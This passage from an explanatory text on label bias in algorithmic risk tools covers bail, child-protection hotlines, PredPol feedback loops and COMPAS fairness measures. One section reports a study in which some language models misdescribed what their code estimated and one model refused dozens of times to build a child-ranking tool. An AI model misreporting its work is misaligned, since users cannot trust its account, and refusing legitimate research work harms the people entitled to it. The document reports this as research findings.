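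The comparison can show whom a strict judge should have detained instead, but, as in lending, it doesn't cover people whom even lenient judges jailed. To predict what would happen if the model replaced the judges' decisions entirely, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for some detained defendants. They projected that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

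In these headline figures, the study uses "crime" to mean missing court. The projected fall of 24.7 percent is therefore a fall in missed hearings. Judging by the evidence from Philadelphia, many of those missed hearings involved no flight and no danger to anyone.

Kleinberg and colleagues considered that judges might have aims besides preventing missed hearings. They call these *omitted payoffs*, meaning harms or benefits that matter to the decision-maker but are missing from the predicted outcome. A judge who seems to predict missed hearings badly may be judging the risk of violence well, or trying to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black defendants. The researchers checked several such aims and found that choosing whom to jail by their predicted risk of missing court also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crime. They also found ways to keep most of the gains while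 jailing a smaller share of minority defendants.

These checks make it hard to defend the judges' decisions to release the defendants ranked riskiest. But the checks cover only aims that are measured in the data. A judge may release a woman because she is the sole carer for her children, and no version of the model includes the harm that detaining her would do to them. The checks on crime also use arrests, so a policy that released fewer people from heavily policed areas and more from lightly policed ones could appear to reduce crime when it mostly reduced detection.

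### What happened when judges received scores

The New York gains come from a simulation in which the model decides. In real courts, judges see a score and then decide for themselves. Kentucky's HB 463 made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Stevenson studied the results, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that she found increases in both missed court dates and pretrial crime. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to stay in jail. That gap closed and then reversed, partly because rural judges responded more to the law. Outside rural areas, the release rate fell from about 70 percent in early 2010 to 55 percent six years later. Mayson notes that the new process disproportionately benefited white defendants because the rural counties were largely white.

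Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute much of this to the choice of outcome. That choice may contribute, but it isn't needed to explain the regional pattern, because judges who respond differently to the same scores will produce a disparity however good the label is. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges depart from scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often when the tool recommends detention than when it recommends release.

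Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing, rather than bail, provides evidence of omitted payoffs. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences when they first received the scores, then gradually relied on them less. Following the tool strictly would have sharply reduced the chance of incarceration and slightly increased reoffending. It would also have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to everyone else's. Judges appear to have resisted this because they weighed age and other considerations as well as the risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that these conflicting objectives are partly why the scores did not detectably reduce crime.

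### When leaving out a feature improves the prediction

A court that has to use rearrest as its label can still choose the inputs. The admissions experiment described earlier suggested that the usual advice, to include every input that improves prediction, can make a tool worse at predicting the outcome the label stands in for. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove when this happens.

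Here Y is rearrest and Y* is reoffending. X stands for the features already in the model and Z for one more that the builder might add. The simple model predicts f = E[Y | X], the average of Y among people with the same X. The complex model predicts g = E[Y | X, Z]. Write d for the adjustment that Z makes to a person's prediction, so that g = f + d. The question is whether the complex model has a larger average squared error against the outcome that matters:

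extra error = E[(g − Y*)²] − E[(f − Y*)²].

Replacing g with f + d and multiplying out gives E[d²] + 2E[d·f] − 2E[d·Y*]. Among people with the same X, the upward and downward adjustments cancel, because f is the average of g. The middle term is therefore zero, which leaves

extra error = E[d²] − 2E[d·Y*].

The first term is never negative, so any adjustment adds error unless it is informative about Y*. The second term measures how informative the adjustment is. If people whose predictions go up are no more likely to reoffend than others with the same X, the complex model is worse.

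When the prediction rises or falls in a straight line with Z, the condition becomes simpler. Let b be the amount by which the proxy changes for each unit of Z among people with the same X, let b* be the average change in the intended outcome, and let V be the average variance of Z among such people. Then

extra error = V × b × (b − 2b*).

If b and b* have opposite signs, this is positive and the builder should drop the feature. That is the paper's rule, and it is cautious. By the same formula, a feature with matching signs also does harm if b* is less than half of b.

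Neighbourhood is the paper's main example. Suppose that where people live has no effect on whether they offend but a large effect on whether they get caught. In these invented figures, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 300 of whom commit an offence in the first year. Police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 20 percent in the other. In the second year, half of the first year's offenders and a tenth of everyone else offend, and police arrest the same percentage of offenders in each neighbourhood as before.

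| First-year record | Patrols | People | Offend in second year | Arrested in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | Heavy | 820 | 130 (16%) | 78 (9.5%) |
| No arrest | Light | 940 | 190 (20%) | 38 (4.0%) |
| Arrest | Heavy | 180 | 90 (50%) | 54 (30%) |
| Arrest | Light | 60 | 30 (50%) | 6 (10%) |

Among people with no past arrest, those under heavy patrols are less likely to offend, because a clean record is stronger evidence of not offending where police are watching. But they are more than twice as likely to be arrested, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will raise their scores when it should lower them. Adding neighbourhood to a model that already includes the arrest record reduces the average squared error in predicting arrests from 0.077 to 0.075, but increases the error in predicting offending from 0.180 to 0.183.

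Before dropping the feature, the builder would need to know the sign of b*, which can't be worked out from the arrest records. Suppose instead that police arrest half of all offenders in both neighbourhoods, and that the first really has more crime: in the first year it has 360 offenders and the second neighbourhood has 120. With suitable reoffending rates, this produces the same arrests in every row of the table. But among people not arrested in the first year, 156 of the 820 in the first neighbourhood offend in the second year (19 percent), compared with 76 of the 940 in the other (8 percent). In this case the neighbourhood helps predict offending, and the builder should keep it. No analysis of the arrest records can distinguish the two cases, however large the dataset.

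Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show the same dependence with data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. They had records of real rearrests but had to simulate offending. In the formula given in their 2023 preprint, the chance of an offence depends on age, past arrests and a term ρ for the effect of neighbourhood. Nobody knows the true value of ρ, so they tried a range, and whether the model should include location depended on the value they assumed. Builders therefore need outside evidence to make that choice. For speeding, researchers have compared tickets with drivers' speeds estimated from the movement of mobile phones. For robbery, the nearest substitutes are surveys of victims and interviews in which people report their own offences.

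### Mayson's mirror and the replies to it

The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that these difficulties come from prediction itself, because every forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, any competent method, whether an algorithm or a judge's intuition, will predict more arrests of Black people. In 2017, the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except three related to alcohol.

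Mayson separates two explanations for such a gap. The records may distort the truth, as with marijuana, or the groups may really commit a particular crime at different rates because of segregation and poverty. She takes no position on which explanation holds for violent crime, but she argues that they call for different responses. If the records are distorted and nobody can correct them, courts should not use them to justify detention. If the records are accurate, changing the algorithm only hides a real difference.

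On this basis, she rejects three popular remedies. The first, removing race and its correlates, can hurt Black defendants. In New Orleans, where she worked, three past arrests were a serious warning sign in a white man but told her almost nothing about a Black man, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". A model without information about race has to treat the two records alike. The second, forcing the scores to be equal, changes the predictions without evidence of what the true risks are. The third, abandoning algorithms, leaves the predictions to judges, who draw on the same past.

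Giving the model race as an input, as the New Orleans example seems to support, lets it discount Black defendants' arrests if the label is sound and only the inputs are distorted. But when the label is rearrest, race can behave like neighbourhood in the table above. The model would learn that a Black defendant is more likely to be arrested again than others with the same record, and it might raise his score for the same reason that Mayson would lower it. She recognises that the choice of target is the deeper problem, and says courts should not settle for predicting "any arrest" just because it is easy to measure.

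Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that models magnify bias rather than mirror it. Using public COMPAS data, they trained a standard model to predict who had a COMPAS score above five. On a measure where 1 means equal treatment, the original scores rated 0.48 and the new model's predictions 0.38. But some widening of this kind is expected even with perfect labels. If everyone in one group has a 45 percent risk and everyone in another has a 55 percent risk, a 50 percent cut-off puts nobody from the first group and everybody from the second in the high-risk category.

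Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly dispute the claim that making a tool fairer reduces public safety, for which they cite Mayson among others. She argues that if groups do differ in how often they commit a crime, a tool adjusted to ignore the difference will miss more crimes by members of the group with the higher rate, and that most of the additional victims will also belong to that group, since most crime takes place within racial groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model so that it rated Black defendants and others as low risk at similar rates, then checked it against rearrests. Among Black defendants, the number rated high risk who were not rearrested fell from 63 to 2, but the number rated low risk who were rearrested rose from 107 to 250. (The article changes the meaning of "false positive" partway through, and these figures follow the reading its argument requires.) They argue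 that this does not show that fairness let 143 more reoffenders go free, which would be the usual conclusion, because rearrest is not the same as reoffending. A model that gets worse at predicting rearrest may not get worse at predicting reoffending.

That much is correct, and the result on dropping features proves that it can happen. But the paper also claims that anyone who believes the original tool was biased should believe that the adjusted one is no less accurate about reoffending. This doesn't follow, because the adjustment could overcorrect and make the tool less accurate. Equal ratings are the right correction only if the true risks are about equal. The paper has no data on offending to check this, and nobody can say how many of the 143 committed a new crime. It cites strong evidence that drug arrests exaggerate Black people's offending, but Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest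 rates for Black offenders in reported assaults and robberies.

Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, objects to scoring individuals at all. He reads arrest records as a description of how the police treat different groups, and thinks data scientists should use them to study that treatment instead of predicting what a defendant will do. Such research could help a city find problems in how its police make arrests, but judges would still have to guess at a defendant's risk.

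Mayson proposes that courts respond to risk with support wherever possible and detain defendants only when nothing else will do. A defendant with a high predicted risk of missing court might then get a reminder and a ride to the courthouse. If the prediction is wrong, he gets help he didn't need, which is less harmful than the weeks in jail that the same error can lead to at a detention hearing.

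## Predictive policing: decisions that change the records they learn from

When a court gives a defendant a ride to his hearing and he attends, the records show that he came but not that the ride was the reason. A model that learns from those records will rate people like him as low risk, and a court that trusts the model may stop offering them rides.

A decision can also change the records without changing what people do. If a police force sends more officers to a district, they will see drug deals that nobody would have reported. Help and deterrence usually make a person or place look safer than it would be if left alone, while closer watching makes it look more dangerous than places nobody is watching. A patrol can have both effects on the same street, by deterring a burglar and catching a drug dealer.

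### Children who look safe because someone helped

Child-protection hotlines show the first effect clearly. A call worker decides whether to open an investigation (D = 1) or not (D = 0), and the agency later sees whether someone calls again about the same child within six months (Y = 1). Each child has two possible outcomes: Y(1), what would happen after an investigation, and Y(0), what would happen without one. The agency only ever sees one of them. To decide which children to investigate, the worker needs to know

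E[Y(0) | X],

the average outcome without an investigation among children with inputs X. A model trained on all past calls estimates E[Y | X] instead, which is the risk given whatever the agency happened to do.

Suppose that, among children with the same inputs, the decision to investigate had nothing to do with what would happen to them. Then the difference between the two quantities is

E[Y | X] − E[Y(0) | X] = p(X) × (E[Y(1) | X] − E[Y(0) | X]),

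where p(X) is the share of those children whom the agency investigated. The records are therefore most misleading about the children whom the agency investigated most often and helped most. These invented figures show how far this can go.

| Type of call | Repeat calls without investigation | Repeat calls with investigation | Share investigated | Repeat calls in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
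| Serious | 60% | 10% | 90% | 15% |
| Mild | 20% | 10% | 10% | 19% |

A model trained on these records would rate the mild calls as riskier than the serious ones. If the agency followed the model and stopped investigating serious calls, the rate of repeat calls about those children would rise from 15 to 60 percent.

One repair is to train only on calls that the agency did not investigate, because under the same assumption

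E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0].

In the table, this gives the correct 60 and 20 percent. As in lending, it fails if the agency investigated every serious call, or if workers acted on something that isn't in the data, such as news that the child's grandmother has moved in.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, compared the two kinds of model on more than 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county investigated about half of them. Zhang and Coston report estimates from these data that 25 percent of calls led to another within six months, and that the figure would have been 30 percent if the county had investigated nobody and 20 percent if it had investigated everybody.

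If the county had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the standard model would have missed nearly half of the children whom the county later removed from their homes. The model trained on uninvestigated calls would have identified 73 percent of them. The standard model predicted removal slightly worse than guessing, with an AU-ROC of 0.48 compared with 0.62 for the other model. Social workers decide whether to remove a child, so this test measures agreement with their judgement, not harm to the child. Even so, a model that ranks these children no better than chance is a poor guide to whom to investigate. Yet the standard model looked better when Coston and colleagues checked both models against the recorded outcomes, as developers usually do.

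### Do language models notice the problem?

Language models that write this kind of code usually use E[Y | X] unless someone guides them. In the experiment by Zhang and Coston described earlier, even the newer models' code addressed the problem in only 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of health-care responses. The researchers suspect that the models did better on employment because they had already been exposed to that dataset, which is well known in causal inference research.

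The researchers wrote seven versions of each request and gave each version to all 11 models 30 times. The simplest version described the data and asked for a prediction. The most detailed version defined E[Y(0) | X], stated the assumption needed to estimate it and told the model to train only on untreated cases. With the most detailed version, 99 to 100 percent of responses contained suitable code. A plain explanation that an investigation might protect a child was enough for the newer models but worked on the older ones only about half the time.

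The near-perfect score is not very reassuring, because an analyst who can write the full instructions already understands the problem. The plain description is more useful because someone at the agency could supply it without knowing any statistics, though they would still have to realise that it matters.

Suitable code also depends on an assumption that the responses seldom stated. When the request said to train only on untreated cases but did not give the assumption, just 2 percent of the older models' suitable responses and 21 percent of the newer models' stated any assumption. When the request described the setting in plain words, 8 percent of the older models' responses misleadingly claimed to estimate risk without intervention, although the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. The newer models almost never did this. One older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 43 times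 to build a tool that ranked individual children.

Another language model graded the responses. A human author checked 105 of the newer models' programs and agreed with the grader on 104. Nobody ran the code, so the study shows which quantity the models tried to estimate but not how well they would have estimated it.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Training on districts without patrols can't fully correct for the effect of patrols on crime records. Records from these districts reflect crime that patrols haven't deterred, but they leave out crimes that only a patrol would have found.

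The best-known software for choosing where to patrol is PredPol, which a US company of the same name began selling in 2012. It divides a city into squares 500 feet across, and for each shift it gives officers a map of the squares with the highest predicted crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the rate of crime in an area at time t:

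λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum adds a temporary boost for each past crime, which occurred at time tᵢ. On average, each crime leads to θ more, and ω sets how quickly the boost fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks, but their instruments record tremors regardless of where the seismologists are, whereas the police learn of many offences only if an officer is nearby.

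Ensign and colleagues study the consequences with a much simpler model, an urn with balls of two colours. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour represents the district where it was recorded. Suppose district A has 11 recorded crimes, district B has 10, and crime is equally common in both. Every morning the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If she finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

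She goes to A with probability 11/21, or 52.4 percent. If her first find is in A, the records become 12 and 10, and A's share rises to 54.5 percent. If it is in B, they become 11 and 11, and A's share falls to 50 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

(11/21) × (12/22) + (10/21) × (11/22) = 11/21.

On average, then, neither the first find nor any later one changes A's share. The records therefore have no tendency to drift towards A or back to an even split. As they build up, A's share settles at a value that depends mostly on where the early finds happened to fall. This value is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 10. A ends up with more than half of the patrols 59 percent of the time, and within five points of an even split only about a third of the time.

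With longer records, each district's share depends more on past patrols and less on chance. If years of heavier patrols had left A with 600 records and B with 400, A's share of the records would stay close to 60 percent indefinitely, even though crime was equally common in both districts.

The runaway loop in the paper's title occurs only if the two districts have different crime rates. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. The odds that the next record comes from B are then always 1.1 times the ratio of B's existing records to A's, so B's share of the records keeps growing. In the long run B gets all the patrols, although it has only slightly more crime. The result is more extreme if the police always go to the district with more records instead of drawing a ball. In the first example, A would get every patrol from the first day, because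 B could never add to its 10 records.

### Correcting the count, and what residents report

The proposed correction is to leave some of the crimes officers find out of the records. A crime found in A is recorded with a probability equal to B's share of the existing records, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. Suppose A has 90 percent of the records, and officers find a crime on one visit in ten in either district. In 100 days they make about 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and find about nine crimes in A and one in B. They record a tenth of the crimes found in A and nine-tenths of those found in B, which comes to 0.9 on average for each district. New records are now added in proportion to crime, so the old imbalance gradually disappears. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to groups they sampled more heavily.

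The correction changes the software's input data, so a police force could apply it without seeing the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it with a version of PredPol in 300 simulated years of patrols. Without the correction, the share of patrols sent to each area varied widely from run to run. The correction kept the shares around the right level, though they were still noisy.

Police also hear about crime from residents, whose calls don't depend on where officers patrol. If residents report crime equally well everywhere, their calls pull the two districts with equal crime back to an even split of patrols. When the districts' crime levels differ, the calls reduce the distortion but don't remove it. In one simulation, an area with 56.7 percent of the crime ended up with all the patrols when police counted only the crimes officers found. If police give equal weight to residents' reports,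 the paper's formula gives the area about 60 percent of patrols. Its share returns to 56.7 percent if police discount only the crimes officers find and count residents' reports in full.

All of this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate in every district. If residents of A call the police about half of all burglaries and residents of B about a quarter, the corrected system will treat A as having twice as many burglaries even if the true numbers are equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption. The model also leaves out deterrence, the usual reason for sending a patrol.

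### Drug arrests in Oakland and victim reports in Bogotá

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California, in a study that brought public attention to feedback loops. They trained PredPol's published algorithm on police records and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. As simulated officers found more drug crime in the places they patrolled, the algorithm kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, many of them poor and home to ethnic minorities.

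Ensign and colleagues reused these data, and their figures show that recorded incidents differed far more between two areas than estimated drug use did, even before any feedback loop began. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and an area picked at random had 7, a factor of 87. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second, a factor of 1.6.

PredPol objected that its product used neither arrests nor drug offences. The makers of HunchLab, a competing product, said they predicted property and violent crime from victims' reports. These are fair objections to treating the Oakland study as a test of the products, because a burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The study still shows what would happen if a force gave the same software its drug arrests.

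Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined the companies' case by testing what happens when a model learns only from crimes that victims report. They used a 2014 survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day the model picked the 50 squares, each one kilometre across, where it predicted the most crime.

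In Usaquén, where people were most often victims and least often told the police, the model predicted only a fifth as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, it predicted 26 percent too many. On average, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model predicted a hot spot there. The simulation had no feedback loop, so these errors would persist even in a system without one.

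The researchers then tried dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. That gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, because the survey couldn't show which squares within a district had the most unreported crime. To correct this, a city would need to survey each of several hundred small areas separately.

Unequal reporting doesn't always hurt the same people. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by one Black person on another, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations of attacker and victim. If that pattern holds in a city, a model trained on victims' reports would send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods. It would send too few to places where people don't call the police because they distrust them.

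In a 2021 investigation, the news site The Markup examined predictions that PredPol had made for real police forces. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites the investigation among studies that raise strong concerns about racial inequity. But a map of predictions can't show by itself why the software picked particular places. A feedback loop, unequal reporting or a real difference in crime could each produce the same map.

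### What patrols did in real cities

In Los Angeles, P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues ran a randomised trial to see whether the software led to biased arrests. On some days the algorithm chose 20 places to patrol, and on others human analysts chose them. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two kinds of day. There were more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but Akpinar and colleagues report that this difference disappeared after adjusting for the amount of crime there.

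This is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts during the trial, but not that either was fair, because analysts who work from the same crime records will have much the same blind spots. The adjustment has a similar weakness if it relies on recorded crime, which patrols can increase. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial didn't examine where patrols would end up after years of retraining, which is the main worry about a feedback loop.

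A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that some predictive patrols produce few new records to feed back into the predictions. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a programme that predicted serious violence, which is more likely than most crime to be recorded even when no officer is nearby. Officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and by 24 percent in chronic ones. An earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols guided by predictions reduced crime.

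Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found both effects in one US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol predicted, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old selection in the background, so Jabri could compare the squares the old method picked before the change, when officers received its maps, with those it picked afterwards, when they no longer did.

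Showing a square on officers' maps reduced serious property and violent crime there by about three crimes per 1,000 shifts, or about 30 percent. Crime didn't move to the surrounding squares. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to increase, although the evidence for this is weaker. Fewer white people were arrested for serious violent crime in and around these squares, with no similar fall for Black people, so the racial gap in these arrests widened. Jabri had no data on officers' movements, so these are the effects of putting a square on the map, whether or not officers went there.

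The two effects would push a retrained model in opposite directions. If patrols prevent burglaries, a model retrained on burglary records will direct officers away from the areas they have been patrolling, perhaps until burglaries there rise again. A model retrained on traffic offences will send officers back to where they have been stopping cars. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes a police force chooses to predict.

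The total number of recorded crimes can't show which effect is stronger. Suppose a street has 20 offences a month and the police record 8 of them. Patrols then reduce offences by a quarter, to 15, but the police record 9 of those, so the force's figures show an increase in crime.

### A simulation of Baltimore that partly contradicts the usual account

Many criticisms of predictive policing compare it with an ideal distribution of patrols, but Semsar and colleagues compared it with hot-spot policing, the older method of sending officers to places with many recent crimes. They used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days from the start of 2019. One version of the older method used a month of records, and another used at least a year, as the predictive system PredPol did. An officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers had a 75 percent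 chance. Each method learned from the crimes that simulated officers detected and, in half of the eight scenarios, from a random 40 percent that residents reported. The scenarios also differed in the number of officers (40 or 400) and whether they covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios, in that its patrols detected the largest share of crimes. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, while this happened in six scenarios with the one-month version of hot-spot policing and three with the longer version. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear after 300 days.

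The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol used data on aggravated assaults, patrols shifted over time towards Black neighbourhoods, as critics would expect. When it used data on all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

These results are evidence against the idea that a feedback loop always disadvantages Black neighbourhoods, and against treating the older method as a safe alternative. They are much weaker evidence about which neighbourhoods in Baltimore have too many police. The simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so if past patrols inflated a neighbourhood's count, sending more officers there looks accurate and fair. It also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, the assumption that failed in Bogotá, and leaves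 out deterrence.

### Lists of people

Some police forces have made predictions about people instead of places. An article in the AI Incident Database describes the Chicago police department's "heat list" of about 400 people whom the department expected, based on location and arrest data, to be involved in violent crime. One of them, McDaniel, had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police, and he was surprised when they came to his door.

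A list like this can create its own loop. If officers watch the people on it more closely, they will catch some of them for offences that they would have missed in anyone else. If those arrests count towards the next list, people will find it hard to get off the list. To apply the urn correction, the department would have to discount the arrests according to how closely it had watched each person, which is much harder to measure than the number of visits to a district.

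### Where police may use these systems

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It does not ban predictions about places. The word "solely" also leaves room for tools that support a human assessment of known facts about a crime. Jorgensen and colleagues mention critics who say the exemptions for police still allow much of what the Act seems to forbid.

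The United Kingdom has no equivalent ban and relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Central government departments have to publish details of their algorithmic tools, but police forces don't, and by 2025 forces had published only two such records. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to assess 13 uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated crime hot-spot mapping would allow it in specific contexts with rigorous checks, while all four that rated predictive profiling of individuals said the police should not use it. Most participants came through the networks of a police programme on racial disparities, so their views may not be typical of the police or the public.

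In the United States, cities and police forces have largely decided for themselves whether to use predictive policing. Almost sixty cities were using PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. Chicago dropped its list in 2019. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018. According to Semsar and colleagues, they did not first study how the tools might work in the city over time.

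## How a proxy outcome distorts measures of fairness

Courts and police forces usually check whether a model treats groups fairly by comparing its predictions with the same kind of records it learned from. If those records miss more events in one group than in another, the check will be wrong too. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that calibration and equal false positive rates both assume that the labels in the test data are true. Papers on these measures often admit that the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

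### What a calibrated score means when recording is uneven

Let d be the chance that an event leaves a record. Let f be the chance that a record appears without an event, as when police arrest an innocent person. If a share r of some people really offend, a share dr have a correct record and a share f(1 − r) have a false one. The recorded risk is therefore

dr + f(1 − r) = (d − f)r + f.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give an equivalent formula, with separate values of d and f for each group. Now take a score s that is calibrated to the record, so that a share s of the people who receive it have a record. Setting s equal to the recorded risk and solving for r gives

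true risk = (s − f) / (d − f).

This requires d to be greater than f, and both to be constant within the group, whatever a person's score.

Suppose that 20 percent of people in each of two groups offend. Police record half of the offences in group A and a quarter of those in group B, and they never arrest the wrong person, so f = 0. The recorded rates are 10 and 5 percent. A score of 10 percent then means a true risk of 20 percent in A (0.10 / 0.50) and 40 percent in B (0.10 / 0.25). A court that detains everyone above that score therefore detains people in A whose true risk is above 20 percent, but people in B only if their true risk is above 40 percent. If false records raised f to 2 percent in A, the same score would mean a true risk of about 17 percent in that group.

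Researchers can seldom check this on real people, because they lack the true outcome. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) could check it for diabetes, because a US health survey gave participants a blood test and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. They trained a model to predict the diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. The model's scores were too low for every group when judged by a label that combined the blood test with the diagnosis. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. Like the hospital algorithm, which was calibrated on cost but not on health, this model was accurate only for the proxy it was trained to predict.

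### False positives that were not false

Suppose groups A and B each have 2,000 people, 1,000 with a true risk of 30 percent and 1,000 with a true risk of 10 percent. A tool rates the first 1,000 in each group high risk and the second 1,000 low risk. It treats the two groups identically, but appears to treat them differently when checked against arrest records.

| Measure | True value, both groups | Measured in A | Measured in B |
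|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high-rated people who offend | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| Share of offenders rated low | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The measured false positive rates are too high because someone who offended, escaped arrest and had a high rating counts as a mistake by the tool. If h is the share of people without a record who did offend, then

measured rate = (1 − h) × true false positive rate + h × share of offenders rated high.

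In group A, 200 of the 1,800 people without a record offended, so h is 11 percent. In group B, 300 of 1,900 did, so h is 16 percent. The error is larger in the group where police miss more crime.

The last row of the table, the *false negative rate*, is correct because the offenders whom the police catch are a representative sample of all offenders in their group. This depends on d being the same for people rated high and people rated low within each group. If police in group A recorded 60 percent of offences by people rated high and 20 percent of offences by people rated low, they would still record half of all offences, but the measured false negative rate would be 10 percent instead of 25 percent.

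An analyst looking at the first row would conclude that the tool exaggerates the risk in group B. A common remedy is to tell the model which group each person belongs to. The new model would predict arrest rates of 15 and 5 percent for the two kinds of people in A, and 7.5 and 2.5 percent in B. These scores are perfectly calibrated to arrests, but with a cut-off of 10 percent, the court would rate half of group A as high risk and nobody in group B. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that fitting a model closely to a biased proxy in every group can, as here, introduce unfairness with respect to the true outcome.

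Here, comparing false positive rates (47 percent and zero) would reveal the problem that calibration hides. Relying on this comparison in general would be unwise, because d is probably not constant. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call the assumption that it is constant unrealistic for arrests. They also tried two methods of estimating how many reoffenders were missing from a set of court records. Both methods assume that the inputs can identify people who are certain to reoffend. For white defendants, one method gave 12 to 18 percent, depending on the model, and the other gave about 55 percent. They attribute the discrepancy to the methods' assumptions, which are unlikely to hold, and to the models' poor performance.

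### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these measures began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). ProPublica collected COMPAS scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. The tool made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among defendants who were charged again, it more often rated white defendants as low risk.

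COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the company's researchers replied that a high rating was followed by a new offence about equally often for Black and white defendants, and that the tool ranked people about equally well within each group, with an AU-ROC of around 0.69. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. On this view, a judge who sees a score of 7 should expect the same risk whatever the defendant's race, so the difference in error rates is not evidence of bias. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) takes a similar position, arguing on philosophical grounds against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

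Both sides had their figures right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that an imperfect tool can't satisfy both standards when base rates differ. For a tool that rates people high or low, the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, and v the share of high-rated people who have the outcome. The tool correctly rates p(1 − FNR) of the group as high. For every v people whom it correctly rates high, there are 1 − v whom it wrongly rates high. Dividing the wrong ratings by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

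FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (the share of people rated high who have the outcome) and the same false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are when everyone it rates high has the outcome, or when it rates no one with the outcome high. For example, with a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent, the false positive rate is 40 percent where the base rate is 50 percent, and 27 percent where the base rate is 40 percent.

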